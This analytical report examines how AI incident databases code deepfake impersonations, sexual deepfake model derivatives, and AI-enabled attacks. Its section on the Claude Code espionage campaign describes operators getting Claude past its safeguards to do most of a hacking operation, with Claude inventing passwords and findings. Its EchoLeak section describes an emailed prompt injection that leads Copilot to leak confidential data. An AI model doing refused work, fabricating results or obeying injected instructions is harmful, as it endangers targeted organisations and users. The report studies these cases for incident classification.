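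OECD AIM has at least three entries for the same event. OECD's *AI Voice Cloning Used to Impersonate U.S. Secretary of State Marco Rubio* (2025) gets the basic facts right. The summary in OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Impersonates U.S. Secretary of State to Target Officials* (2025) wrongly names the impersonated official as Antony Blinken, Rubio's predecessor. Many of the Japanese headlines behind that entry mention only the office, so the model probably supplied the outdated name itself. OECD's *AI Deepfakes Used to Impersonate Marco Rubio in Political Scams* (2025) mixes the case with a $25 million fraud, a new detection product and a Danish copyright bill.

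The monitor also labelled one of two articles with the same Japanese headline an incident and the other a hazard. If the attempts failed, "hazard" fits the OECD's definition better, unless the impersonation itself violated Rubio's rights. The case is a near harm under AIID's rules because the recipients, rather than a safeguard in the software, seem to have stopped it.

### Tracing the Biden robocall

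Pindrop, which sells deepfake detection, published an analysis of a 39-second recording four days after the Biden calls. The company's chief executive explains the method in *Pindrop Reveals TTS Engine Behind Biden AI Robocall* (Balasubramaniyan, 2024).

1. The software filtered out silence and noise and reduced the audio to telephone quality, so that the result would not depend on details that a phone line removes.
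2. It divided the recording into 155 segments of a quarter of a second and scored each from 0 (synthetic) to 1 (authentic). After the first two seconds the scores stayed below 0.3, Pindrop's threshold for a real voice.
3. A neural network turned the audio into a "fakeprint", a list of numbers that represents the traces left by speech software.
4. Pindrop compared the fakeprint with 122 text-to-speech systems and found a 99% likelihood that the tool was ElevenLabs "or a TTS system using similar components".

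The 99% is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a different product built from similar parts would also fit the second half of that finding. Pindrop could also match the recording only to systems it had already collected. As a check, Pindrop ran the recording through ElevenLabs' own classifier, which gave an 84% probability that the audio came from ElevenLabs.

In March 2024 the fact-checking site PolitiFact repeated that check with a copy from the New Hampshire attorney general's office. *AI-generated audio deepfakes are increasing* (Tuquero, 2024) reports that the same classifier gave a 2% probability that the audio was made with ElevenLabs. The reason for the difference is unknown, but Pindrop may have used a different file, and compression can destroy the traces that such tools look for. A coder who relied on this classifier would have judged ElevenLabs very likely or very unlikely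 to be the tool used, depending on which copy they had.

Better evidence came from the people involved. By 27 January ElevenLabs had banned an account over the audio, according to Fortune (2024). In February Carpenter, a New Orleans magician, said that Kramer, a political consultant, had hired him to make the audio, and supported this with text messages, call logs and payment records, according to NBC News' *A magician says a Democratic operative paid him* (2024). In a CNN report carried by KRDO, a Colorado television station, he also said he had used ElevenLabs. Kramer admitted commissioning the call. The FCC, the US communications regulator, fined him $6 million in its *Forfeiture Order* (2024).

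Pindrop's analysis alone would have justified only "probably ElevenLabs". Carpenter named the tool after Pindrop had published its finding, so his statement alone might have added little. But ElevenLabs, which could check its own customer records, had acted before he went public. His statement and the company's action together make the attribution close to certain.

The same could still happen in the Rubio case if someone confesses or investigators share the voicemails with voice-cloning companies. Investigators may already have done so without announcing it. "Not publicly identified" is therefore a more accurate value for the tool than "unknown".

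### Placeholder, blank or probability

When a tool is unidentified, AIID usually enters a generic placeholder in the field where a company's name would go. The Rubio record lists the developers as "Deepfake technology developers" and "Synthetic audio generation technology developers". It also lists both among the implicated systems, although developers are not systems.

The AI Incident Database's page for the first placeholder, *Deepfake technology developers*, lists incidents involving fake nude images of schoolgirls in New Jersey, North Korean workers who used false identities to get remote jobs, and a fake cookware giveaway. It also lists a disinformation campaign that reportedly used OpenAI's ChatGPT and DALL-E 3, so the label doesn't reliably mean that the tool is unknown.

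Other placeholders overlap with it. The AI Incident Database's entry for *Voice cloning technology developers* lists three incidents, two of which also appear under "Deepfake technology developers". A test copy of the site has an entry for *Unknown deepfake technology developer*, and the main site has one for *Unnamed deepfake technology developers*. Dropping the word "unknown" from such labels, as the database seems to have done in some cases, makes it harder to tell a missing answer from a deliberate category.

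A second option is to leave the field blank, and a third is to divide each incident among the likely developers by probability. To see how much this choice matters, suppose a database contains ten voice-cloning incidents. Company A made the tool in four and Company B in one. Nobody has identified the tool in the other five, but for each, a forensic test gives a 60% probability for A, 10% for B and 30% for some other developer.

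| Developer | Blank | One placeholder | Two placeholders | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Company B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Deepfake technology developers | – | 5 | 5 | – |
| Synthetic audio developers | – | – | 5 | – |
| Some other developer | – | – | – | 1.5 |
| Total | 5 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| Company A's share | 80% | 40% | 27% | 70% |

Company A's share ranges from 27% to 80% across the columns, even though the incidents are the same. Leaving the field blank drops half of the incidents from the count. If one placeholder is used, it becomes the "developer" with the most incidents. With two placeholders, as in the Rubio record, each unattributed incident counts twice.

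Splitting an incident among developers by probability keeps the total count correct, but the shares are only as accurate as the test that produced them. ElevenLabs' classifier would have assigned the company either 0.84 or 0.02 of the Biden robocall. Assigning each of the five incidents entirely to its most likely developer is worse, because it would raise Company A's count from 4 to 9. Forensic tests may also identify well-known products more often, because test makers collect samples from those products. A company that offers a public classifier or reports the accounts it bans is also easier to identify than one that does neither, so any count by developer will probably make the more open company look worse.

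The best choice is to leave the name blank when it is unknown and always require a status: "confirmed", "suspected", "not publicly identified" or "not yet researched". A separate field could list candidates with their probabilities, the test used and its date. Counts by developer should include only confirmed names and give the number of unattributed incidents beside them.

Someone also has to update the status. In September 2026 the AI Incident Database's *Incident 628*, its record of the Biden robocall, still listed both developer and deployer as "Unknown", although the description on the same page names Kramer and Carpenter. A researcher who searched by developer for ElevenLabs would miss one of the few deepfakes whose tool is known.

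### What metadata, watermarks and detectors can establish

Provenance metadata is a signed record attached to a file that shows which tool created the file and any later edits. A valid signature is strong evidence of where the file came from, but not that its content is true. Missing metadata proves almost nothing, because many apps remove it when a user uploads a file, and phone calls transmit only sound.

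A watermark is a pattern in the sound or image itself, too faint for people to notice, that can survive some copying and compression. If a company's detector finds that company's watermark, the file was probably made with the company's tool. If the detector finds nothing, the audio may have come from another company's tool or from a downloadable model whose user switched the watermark off, or it may be a copy that lost its watermark in editing.

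Detectors such as Pindrop's need no cooperation from the tool's maker. They look for statistical traces of synthesis, so they can miss fake audio or flag real audio as fake. Of the four free tools that PolitiFact tried on the Biden robocall, only one flagged it as likely AI, with a score of 69.7%. Another labeled it "likely human", and a third returned only error messages. V.S. Subrahmanian, a computer scientist at Northwestern University whose group had tested 14 detectors, told PolitiFact that he could not recommend any of them. Those results date from early 2024 and don't show how accurate detectors are in 2026, but noise and compression still remove traces, and a detector may not have been trained on audio from the newest tools.

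All of these methods need a recording. The news reports on the Rubio case describe the voicemails but do not include them, so outside researchers have nothing to test. The House Democrats also asked whether the State Department would adopt ways to authenticate its own messages. Authentication could help a foreign minister decide whether to trust a voicemail, but it would not reveal which tool produced a fake one.

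### When AI use is only suspected

The Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, which Walker, Schiff and Schiff introduced in 2024, organises its entries by the fake rather than by the tool that made it. It collects political deepfakes and their metadata, and researchers add descriptive codes drawn from political science, communication and misinformation studies. Paeth and colleagues cite it as a specialised database that can apply expertise to one type of incident. It also includes "cheapfakes", which people make with simple edits such as slowing down a video, so a case can qualify without proof that anyone used AI. This approach works well for clips that circulate in public, but it is less suited to voicemails that only a few officials have heard.

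It is harder for a general AI incident database to avoid the question of whether AI was used. If AIID accepted only proven uses of AI, it would have to leave out most deepfakes, because the person who knows how the fake was made usually has good reason to keep quiet. It would also have to leave out cases like the Biden robocall for the weeks before anyone confessed, when a warning is most useful. But people could copy voices and writing styles long before AI, and some now blame AI for anything that sounds odd, so counting every suspected case would make AI impersonation look more common than it is.

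As with the court filings, a record can mark AI use as suspected, but an editor should open a record only when someone with access to the evidence gives AI as the explanation. The Rubio case qualifies because the State Department investigated it and told its diplomats that AI was involved. The evidence of AI use is probably stronger for the voicemails than for the texts, which a person could have written without AI.

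The evidence of AI use is weaker in a similar case from May 2025. Someone posing as Susie Wiles, President Trump's chief of staff, messaged and called prominent people. Lee reports, citing The Wall Street Journal, that some of them heard a voice like hers that "may have been generated" by AI. The impostor also seemed to have obtained the contacts from her phone, which could have made even a human mimic convincing. An editor should keep the reports on file and wait for an account from someone who has examined a recording.

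The State Department's cable also described a campaign in which hackers linked to Russian intelligence posed as an invented department official to get into people's Gmail accounts. CBS News' account of the campaign doesn't mention AI. The aim was much the same as in the Rubio case, and investigators even had a suspect, but without any sign of AI the campaign belongs in a database of cyberattacks.

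## Open-weight models and their derivatives: sexual deepfake generators

The tool used in the Rubio case is unknown. Victims of sexual deepfakes, by contrast, often know which app made the images, but not which model the app runs on or who altered that model. Many of these apps are "nudify" tools, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. In every incident where Li and colleagues could identify the nudify tool, it was built on an open-source model.

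Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it and alter its trained parameters, or weights, to make a derivative. One common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on file. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, the add-on supplies two much smaller matrices, B and A, and the derivative uses W + BA in place of W. A user needs both the add-on and the base model to make an image, so at least two parties contribute to the result.

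### The Oxford study

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) of the Oxford Internet Institute counted derivatives published on two model-hosting sites, Civitai and Hugging Face, for making images of real people.

The researchers first collected every model on Civitai with the tag "Celebrity". By December 2024 there were 34,439, and they had been downloaded about 14.9 million times since November 2022. Four-fifths were LoRA add-ons. One user had uploaded 975 models, while about half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one. Not all of the subjects were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

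The researchers then labelled 15,349 derivatives of two base-model families by hand, using each one's name and description. They left out derivatives with few downloads.

| | Stable Diffusion | Newer family, released August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Derivatives labelled | 10,991 | 4,358 |
| Made to depict a real person | 810 (7%) | 1,271 (29%) |
| Of these, on Civitai | 799 | 1,085 |
| Of these, on Hugging Face | 11 | 186 |

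About 96% of the derivatives made to depict a real person depicted a woman.

These are counts of models, not victims or sexual images. Only 257 of the 2,081 derivatives that depicted real people met the study's test for sexual content, which relied on the model's name. Hawkins and colleagues suspect that uploaders hid their purpose to comply with the sites' rules. The researchers generated no images, for ethical reasons, so they could not check what the models produced. They also could not count models that people kept private.

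*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) found a similar pattern in a larger dataset of over 230,000 Civitai models and 40 million images. Sexual content had risen disproportionately, and a significant number of the models imitated real people.

### From base model to user

A sexual deepfake may involve five parties, and each could have prevented something different.

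| Party | Could have prevented | Can still log |
|---|---|---|
| Base-model developer | Sexual images in the training data; release without filters | Versions, training data and safeguards, but not use on other people's computers |
| Fine-tuner | Training on someone's photos without consent | Base model and training images |
| Hosting site | Publication without proof of consent | Uploader, date, file and number of downloads |
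| Application operator | Each individual image | Photos, outputs, accounts and payments |
| User | Making and sharing the image | Original photo and app used |

Hosting sites can enforce their rules when they choose to. Hawkins and colleagues cite a report by Thorn, a child-protection organisation, that Civitai had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material, and they themselves found no models on the site designed to produce photorealistic images of minors. The rules left a gap for adults, because Civitai banned sexual images of real people on its own pages but did not clearly ban models that could make them. An uploader could therefore comply by advertising such a model with pictures of the person clothed.

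Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, citing pressure from payment processors and new laws, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Copies remained on other sites. That July, a reporter looked up Wagner and Cetinic's data in an archive of Civitai models and followed the archive's links to re-uploaded copies, as described in 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Civitai's download count for a model therefore excludes downloads of copies hosted elsewhere.

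The application operator has the most control, because every photo passes through its servers, but it is also the party least likely to cooperate. Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024) traced one nudify app to a loose network of companies and found that its supposed chief executive was an AI-generated image. According to ISD's *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026), many such sites display familiar payment options but often route the money through cryptocurrency intermediaries, which makes enforcement harder. Mainstream social media platforms also hold useful logs, because they sent more than 5.7 million visits to sites and apps with these tools.

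Recent legal measures are aimed at different parties:

- The US Take It Down Act of May 2025 requires services that host users' content to take down intimate images published without consent, whether real or computer-generated, as Rosenfeld and Myers (2025), in *2025 Take It Down Act*, explain.
- Since August 2026 Minnesota has banned apps and websites that let users make such images, with fines of up to $500,000, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026). A federal judge declined to block the law in September, as Klasfeld (2026), in *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban*, reported.
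- San Francisco ordered Apple and Google to remove nudify apps from their stores, according to OECD's *San Francisco Orders Apple and Google to Remove AI 'Nudify' Apps* (2026).

A researcher who wanted to know whether any of these measures reduced harm would need records that identify the party it applies to.

### One incident, two ways of coding it

In October 2023, students at Westfield High School in New Jersey learned that male classmates had allegedly made fake nude images of girls at the school. The AI Incident Database lists the case as Incident 597, with 57 reports. According to one of those reports, a federal lawsuit tied the images to a particular nudify app.

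In October 2025 a 17-year-old from New Jersey sued over an image that a classmate had allegedly made of her with the same app in 2023. Indicator's *Taking an AI nudifier to court* reports that her complaint says a company registered in the British Virgin Islands is behind the app and two siblings in Belarus run it. The app's operators say they block all attempts to make images of minors or of people who have not consented. According to India Weekly, the suit also names Telegram as a nominal defendant because the messaging service hosted bots that gave access to the app.

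The table shows the codes for Westfield beside those for an earlier case, in which users of the message board 4chan made pornographic deepfakes of celebrities. The AI Incident Database lists that case as *Stable Diffusion Abused by 4chan Users to Deepfake Celebrity Porn*.

| Field | Westfield, 2023 | Celebrities, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| **AIID's fields** | | |
| Developer | The app's developers; three generic groups | Stability AI, Runway, LAION, EleutherAI, CompVis LMU |
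| Deployer | Unnamed male students; five generic groups | Stability AI |
| **Separate fields** | | |
| Base model | Not publicly identified | Stable Diffusion |
| Derivative | Not publicly identified | None reported |
| Model host | Not publicly identified | 4chan, where a copy reportedly leaked |
| Application operator | British Virgin Islands company (alleged) | None reported |
| User | Male classmates (alleged) | 4chan users |

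With a single developer field, the app's makers appear responsible for the Westfield images, and a group of AI companies and research organisations appears responsible for the celebrity images, although the harm was similar. The celebrity record lists Stability AI as developer, deployer and harmed party, and mentions the people who made the images only in its title and description. Separate fields include the users in the 2022 case. For Westfield, they show that nobody has publicly identified the first three parties in the chain, which a reader of the current record could easily miss.

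OECD AIM entries also differ in what they treat as the AI system. It is the base model in *AI Image Generator Stable Diffusion Used for Non-Consensual Pornography and Misinformation* (2022) and the hosting site in *AI Platform Civitai Profits from Nonconsensual Deepfake Porn via Bounty System* (2023).

Even five fields may be too few. The 2025 complaint alleges that several other nudify sites process their images through this app's API. If so, the app is the operator in some incidents and a supplier in others. Offlimits (2025), a Dutch centre against online abuse, found that ten nudify sites worked in broadly the same way, which could mean that they share a supplier or that they copy one another. A coder should be able to add a supplier without replacing the operator.

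### Identifying a derivative

The uploader's own declarations are the easiest evidence to get. A model's page often names its base model and licence, and some licences require anyone who publishes a derivative to keep a notice of its origin. Nobody checks most of these declarations, and an operator that lies about who runs it, for example by inventing a chief executive, is unlikely to keep a licence notice.

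A file hash can show that two files are the same. Hosting sites can use hashes to block exact copies of models they have removed. Further training, or just saving the weights in another format, produces a new hash, so a mismatch does not show that two models are unrelated.

Statistical tests of lineage compare the weights themselves. Training normally starts from random numbers, so the weights of two separately trained models have a correlation close to zero. A derivative stays close to its parent. If fine-tuning adds a change 5% as large as the original weights, in an unrelated direction, the correlation between parent and derivative is

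1 / √(1 + 0.05²) ≈ 0.999

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues developed such tests in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025). Their tests correctly identified every related pair among 21 open-weight language models. They also designed a version for networks that someone has rearranged to hide their origin. These results are for language models, so the error rates for image models could differ.

Removing safeguards does not usually hide a model's lineage. If the safeguard is a separate filter, someone can delete it without changing the weights, so the hash will match whether or not the filter was running. If someone retrains the model to remove a restriction, the hash changes, but a lineage test should still work.

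Merged models are harder to trace. A model made by averaging several derivatives of the same base model will still closely resemble the base. To check whether a particular derivative went into it, a tester subtracts the base weights from both and correlates the differences. If the merge averages k derivatives whose changes to the base are equally large and unrelated, the correlation is 1/√k, which is 0.71 for two derivatives and 0.32 for ten. That is detectable, but only if the tester has the base and the suspected derivative. Derivatives trained on similar pictures may also have similar changes, so the tester could identify the wrong one.

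All of these tests need the model file, which a nudify site keeps on its own servers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) instead compares outputs, checking whether a suspected derivative agrees with its supposed parent more often than unrelated models do. Among more than 600 language models, the test found 80–90% of all derivatives, and 90–95% of the models it flagged were real derivatives, so up to one accusation in ten would be wrong. Testing a nudify site this way could also require generating the kind of images that the Oxford researchers refused to make. A court order or an insider is more likely to reveal which model a site's generator was derived from.

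A field that marks a model as a derivative should also record the basis for that claim: a declaration by the uploader, a hash match, an inference from a lineage test, or confirmation by a court or the operator.

### Should the record name the base developer?

The best argument for naming the developer is that some causes originate with the developer. Uploads of "Celebrity" models to Civitai jumped in August 2024, when the newer model family came out. Hawkins and colleagues think its quality and cheap fine-tuning helped cause the rise. Researchers can find this pattern only if they know which base model each derivative uses. Developers also decide what to filter from the training data and when to release the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found no commonly adopted standards for deciding when to release weights, and incident records could help in writing them.

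The argument against is that the developer may have had no control when the harm occurred. *Public Safety*, from the US government agency NTIA, notes that people can use derivatives of an open model for harm without its developer knowing. Hawkins and colleagues concede that fine-tuning limits what filters can achieve. In the 2022 case, a copy had reportedly leaked before the release date, so Stability AI may not have chosen when it lost control of the model. A popular base model will also appear in more incidents simply because more people use it.

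Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open-Weight Models* acknowledges that removing safeguards from open-weight models can take only minutes, but argues for reviewing these models anyway. Hugging Face's *2024 NTIA Response* (2024) says that decisions throughout development and deployment shape the risks.

On balance, databases should name the base model, but in its own field instead of the general developer field. Coders should also record which safeguards the model had at release and whether its developer could still change or stop it at the time of the harm. Comparisons of base models should use rates. In the Oxford sample, the newer family had about 1.6 times as many deepfake derivatives as Stable Diffusion, but the share of its derivatives that were for deepfakes was four times as large.

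Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on the EU's AI Act, a person who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model, with a developer's duties, only if the change is significant. As a guide, a change is significant if it uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the modifier cannot find out that figure, the threshold is usually a third of 10²³ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²². The new provider's duties cover only the modification.

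Most sexual deepfake models fall far below this threshold. Hawkins and colleagues mention a tutorial that advertises LoRA training in 15 minutes on a consumer machine. At roughly 10¹⁴ operations a second, that comes to 9 × 10¹⁶ operations, less than 1/300,000 of the threshold. The threshold suits a law about the duties of large developers, but a database that adopted it would leave out the fine-tuner, even one who trained the model on one woman's photos.

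### Reporting beyond the large developers

A base developer cannot report uses of its model that it cannot see. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, raise this problem with New York's RAISE Act, which regulates developers of the most expensive models. They argue that reporting should cover the whole deployment supply chain, and that rules should consider a system's autonomy, tools and setting as well as its training compute.

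They are especially concerned about agents (AI systems that take actions through software tools) that run on a user's own computer. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running locally could power a worm (a program that spreads from device to device) that adapted its strategy as it spread. When the model runs locally, the developer's servers hold no record of what the agent did.

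New York's governor has partly acknowledged the difficulty. A memo quoted by Longterm Wiki says developers will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours of identifying them. If an unaffiliated third party modified the model, the report may describe the limitations the developer faced. That would make the report more honest, but it requires nothing of the third party.

Matias and Zhang also want reporting to be easier and to follow common standards. This would help a hosting site that finds an abusive model, or a school that finds images made with one. But it would do little to make the operators of nudify sites report themselves, so information about those sites will have to come from victims, hosts, app stores and payment companies.

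## Misuse, malfunction or attack: the Claude Code espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its coding agent. It could do so because it can see how customers use its Claude models, which developers of open-weight models usually cannot. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how operators used Claude Code to try to break into roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the attempts succeeded. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002. The company investigated for ten days, banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations.

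### How much Claude did

The operators bypassed the safeguards that should have made Claude refuse. People chose the targets and approved a few important steps, such as using stolen passwords or deciding which data to take. Anthropic estimated from the pace and volume of requests that Claude did 80–90% of the remaining hands-on work. In a shorter web summary, Anthropic said people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign.

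The percentage depends on what is measured. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. Measured by time, the human share was between about 1% and 14%. But this leaves out the software framework that directed Claude, which people had to build first. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called the framework the hardest part of the system. He said the operation was not fully automatic but would have taken a team of about ten people without Claude.

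Claude also made things up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

Outside experts questioned the automation figure and the evidence. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, found 90% hard to believe and described the operation as "a hybrid model" under human direction, according to Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, technical traces other organisations could look for in their own systems. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared them privately. China's foreign ministry said the company had made its accusation without evidence, according to Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored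 Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*.

Nearly everything public about the campaign therefore comes from Anthropic. The company is the best available source on how the operators used Claude, but its account is weaker evidence of who they were. Anthropic also had mixed incentives, because the case embarrassed it but also advertised what its model could do.

Some errors came from people repeating the account. Anthropic first wrote that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this the next day to thousands of requests in total, "often multiple per second". The earlier figure still appears in one of the 34 reports attached to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1263*. CyberScoop's article opened by reporting at least 30 breaches, but Anthropic had claimed about 30 targets.

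### Three codes, and why one is not enough

Coders could describe an event like this with one of three codes:

- **Misuse:** a user pursues harm with the system.
- **Malfunction:** the system fails and causes harm that nobody intended.
- **Adversarial exploitation:** a third party turns the system against its user or owner.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A developer can ban a user who misuses its system, but a ban would punish the victim after an adversarial exploitation and leave the fault in place after a malfunction. Robert Williams's arrest was a malfunction, since the police presumably did not intend to arrest the wrong man.

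"Misuse" is the best single label for the espionage campaign, but it leaves out two failures. Claude did work that its developer had trained it to refuse, which made the harm possible, and it invented some of its results, which hindered the operators. If a coder added "malfunction" because of the invented passwords, an analyst would count them as a cause of the harm, although they probably reduced it.

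The OECD's automated monitor made this mistake. OECD's *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025) combines dozens of news articles and explains how the monitor labelled each one. Most of the explanations describe use or misuse of Claude. But the one for an article from Chosun, a South Korean newspaper, states that "misuse and malfunction (hallucinations)" had a direct role in enabling the attacks. For a Business Insider article, the monitor used "malfunction or misuse", the same phrase it used for the wrongful arrest in Detroit.

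### EchoLeak: the user as target

In June 2025 Aim Security, an AI security company, disclosed a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's emails and work files. An attacker could send someone an email containing a prompt injection. When the recipient later asked Copilot for something, Copilot could retrieve that email and send confidential data to the attacker, even if the recipient had not clicked on anything in the email.

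INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's list of known vulnerabilities, gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft dealt with the flaw before it became public, according to Dark Reading's *Researchers Detail Zero-Click Copilot Exploit 'EchoLeak'* (2025).

*The Agent Incident Registry* (AIR), a catalogue of 487 agent-related events (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), classifies EchoLeak as a demonstrated capability because nobody has documented harm to a customer, although a paper it cites describes EchoLeak as a "real-world" exploit in its title. AIR records the outcome separately from who acted and how the event became public.

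The OECD's monitor is less careful about this. Its entry *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data* (2024) covers earlier prompt-injection flaws that researchers found in Copilot. The summary describes what attackers could have done, but the explanation calls the case a "realized" attack.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026) distinguishes safety incident reporting, which is about protecting outsiders from an AI system, from security incident reporting, which is about protecting the system from malicious outsiders. In a conventional security report, an attacker exploits a weakness and the system's operator is the victim. EchoLeak fits that pattern, but in the espionage campaign the people operating Claude Code were the attackers, and the victims were organisations that may never have used it.

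### CSET's six mechanisms

Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, used more than 200 incidents that CSET had already annotated to identify six ways in which AI leads to harm, then checked the list against a random sample of 200 from AIID. Several mechanisms can apply to the same incident. Coded by hand, the two cases look like this:

| Mechanism | Meaning | Espionage campaign | EchoLeak |
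|---|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer built the system to do harm | Not Claude; arguably the operators' framework | No |
| AI misuse | Someone uses the system for harm against the developer's intentions | Yes | No |
| Attack on an AI system | A cyberattack changes what the system does | Yes, because the operators bypassed safeguards | Yes, but only demonstrated |
| AI failure | An error, malfunction or bias causes harm | Debatable | Debatable |
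| Failure of human oversight | A person supervising the system fails to catch a problem | No | No |
| Integration harm | A working system does harm because it does not suit its setting | No | No |

The espionage campaign and EchoLeak both count as attacks because Hoffmann includes jailbreaks under "attack" and treats them as a kind of prompt injection. Under the narrower definitions, a user jailbreaks a model, while a prompt injection works against the user. The six mechanisms can still separate the cases, but only if the coder marks every mechanism that applies. The campaign then gets "misuse" and "attack", while EchoLeak gets only "attack". A coder who had to choose one mechanism could reasonably put both cases under "attack".

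Whether the campaign counts as an "AI failure" is debatable because Hoffmann defines the term broadly enough to include any malfunction. A safeguard that does not stop a prohibited request has arguably malfunctioned, but by the same reasoning, so has a lock that a burglar picks. If coders count every bypassed safeguard as an AI failure, the category will include most misuse of chatbots and agents. It was already the largest category, with 89 of the 200 incidents in the sample.

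For 48 of the 200, Hoffmann could not tell whether someone had built a harmful system or misused an ordinary one, because outsiders rarely know which model was involved. The nudify apps raise this problem. Anthropic identified the model used in the espionage campaign, but the campaign is still hard to classify because AIID lists both Claude Code and the operators' own framework, which they built for break-ins, as implicated systems. The choice between design and misuse therefore depends partly on whether the coder counts that framework as part of "the AI system".

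### The MIT causal fields

The MIT scheme classifies the cause of an incident by whether the main cause was a human, an AI or something else, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. The automatic coding of the espionage campaign in AIID is "human", "intentional" and "post-deployment", which is correct but incomplete.

EchoLeak can be coded in two ways. A coder who focuses on the attacker who would use the flaw would choose "human", "intentional" and "post-deployment", the same values as for the espionage campaign, so the fields would not show whether the user was the attacker or the target. A coder who focuses on the flaw itself would choose "unintentional" and "pre-deployment", which the scheme defines to include vulnerabilities caused by programming errors, but this would leave out the attacker.

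The timing field adds little in any case, because 958 (97%) of the 988 incidents coded under this scheme in the AI Incident Database are post-deployment.

The totals also reveal a problem with the intent field. It has 416 intentional incidents, but only 281 incidents have a human as the main cause and 8 have "other". Even if all 289 of those were intentional, at least 127 intentional incidents must have an AI as their main cause:

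416 − (281 + 8) = 127

Few of these can be cases of an AI forming its own harmful plan. More likely, a person intended the harm and the coding model selected the AI because it produced the harmful output. The definitions allow this, since one of their examples of an intentional risk is an AI that someone programmed to deceive. But an analyst cannot tell from these fields who intended the harm.

The MIT scheme's risk categories do separate the two cases when they are coded correctly. EchoLeak belongs under security vulnerabilities and attacks on AI systems, and the espionage campaign under cyberattacks. The automatic coding instead put the campaign under "disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale", probably because of the word "espionage".

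### An earlier taxonomy of misuse

*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind taxonomy based on about 200 reported cases from January 2023 to March 2024, divides misuse into exploiting a generative system's capabilities and compromising the system itself. The espionage campaign falls under both categories, while EchoLeak falls only under the second because it was a prompt injection.

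The taxonomy dates from a time when most misuse involved generated content, such as impersonation and fake evidence. It fits the bypassing of Claude's safeguards better than the break-in that followed, much of which Claude carried out. It also covers only misuse, so it has no category for malfunctions.

### A rule based on four fields

A more reliable approach is to record the facts in separate fields and derive the label from them:

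| Field | Espionage campaign | EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone intend harm? | Yes | Hypothetical attacker |
| Whose intent? | The user's | A third party's |
| Did a safeguard fail? | Yes; Claude did not refuse, though monitoring later caught the activity | Yes, in a demonstration; Copilot acted on an outsider's instructions |
| Who was the target? | About 30 outside organisations | Copilot's user and the user's employer |
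| **Derived label** | **Misuse** | **Adversarial exploitation, demonstrated only** |

The label follows from the first two fields, and the target serves as a check:

1. If the user intended harm, the label is misuse.
2. If a third party intended harm and took control of a system that someone else was using, the label is adversarial exploitation.
3. If the developer built the system to do harm, the label is CSET's harm by design.
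4. If nobody intended harm and the system failed, the label is malfunction. If it worked as planned and still did harm, the label is integration harm.
5. If two parties intended harm, the coder records both and assigns both labels.

A safeguard failure never changes an incident's label. It has its own field because it helps identify who could have prevented the harm. The separate field also lets analysts count every incident in which a model's safeguards failed, whether a user or an outsider was behind it. Errors that did not contribute to the harm, such as Claude's invented passwords, belong in the description.

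The researchers who found EchoLeak meant no harm, so a literal reading of the first field would make it a malfunction. For a demonstrated flaw, the coder should instead enter the intent of an attacker who would exploit it and mark that intent as hypothetical.

Under the rule, the label depends on a party's role, which is often easier to establish than the party's identity or motive. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop it was odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose maker was likely to catch them, and suggested that they wanted to be seen. The label would stay the same if she is right, or if Anthropic blamed the wrong country, because the operators were still users who intended to break into other people's systems.

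### Where coders would still disagree

Incidents involving insiders are hard to classify. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) describes a flaw that let users, including malicious employees, reach sensitive files through Copilot without leaving a trace in the audit log. An employee who did this would be a user pursuing harm, but would also be turning the system against its owner. Under the rule, this is "misuse" because the employee is not a third party. A security team might well object and treat it like any other attack on the company. The monitor called the flaw a "malfunction", which is also reasonable if nobody exploited it.

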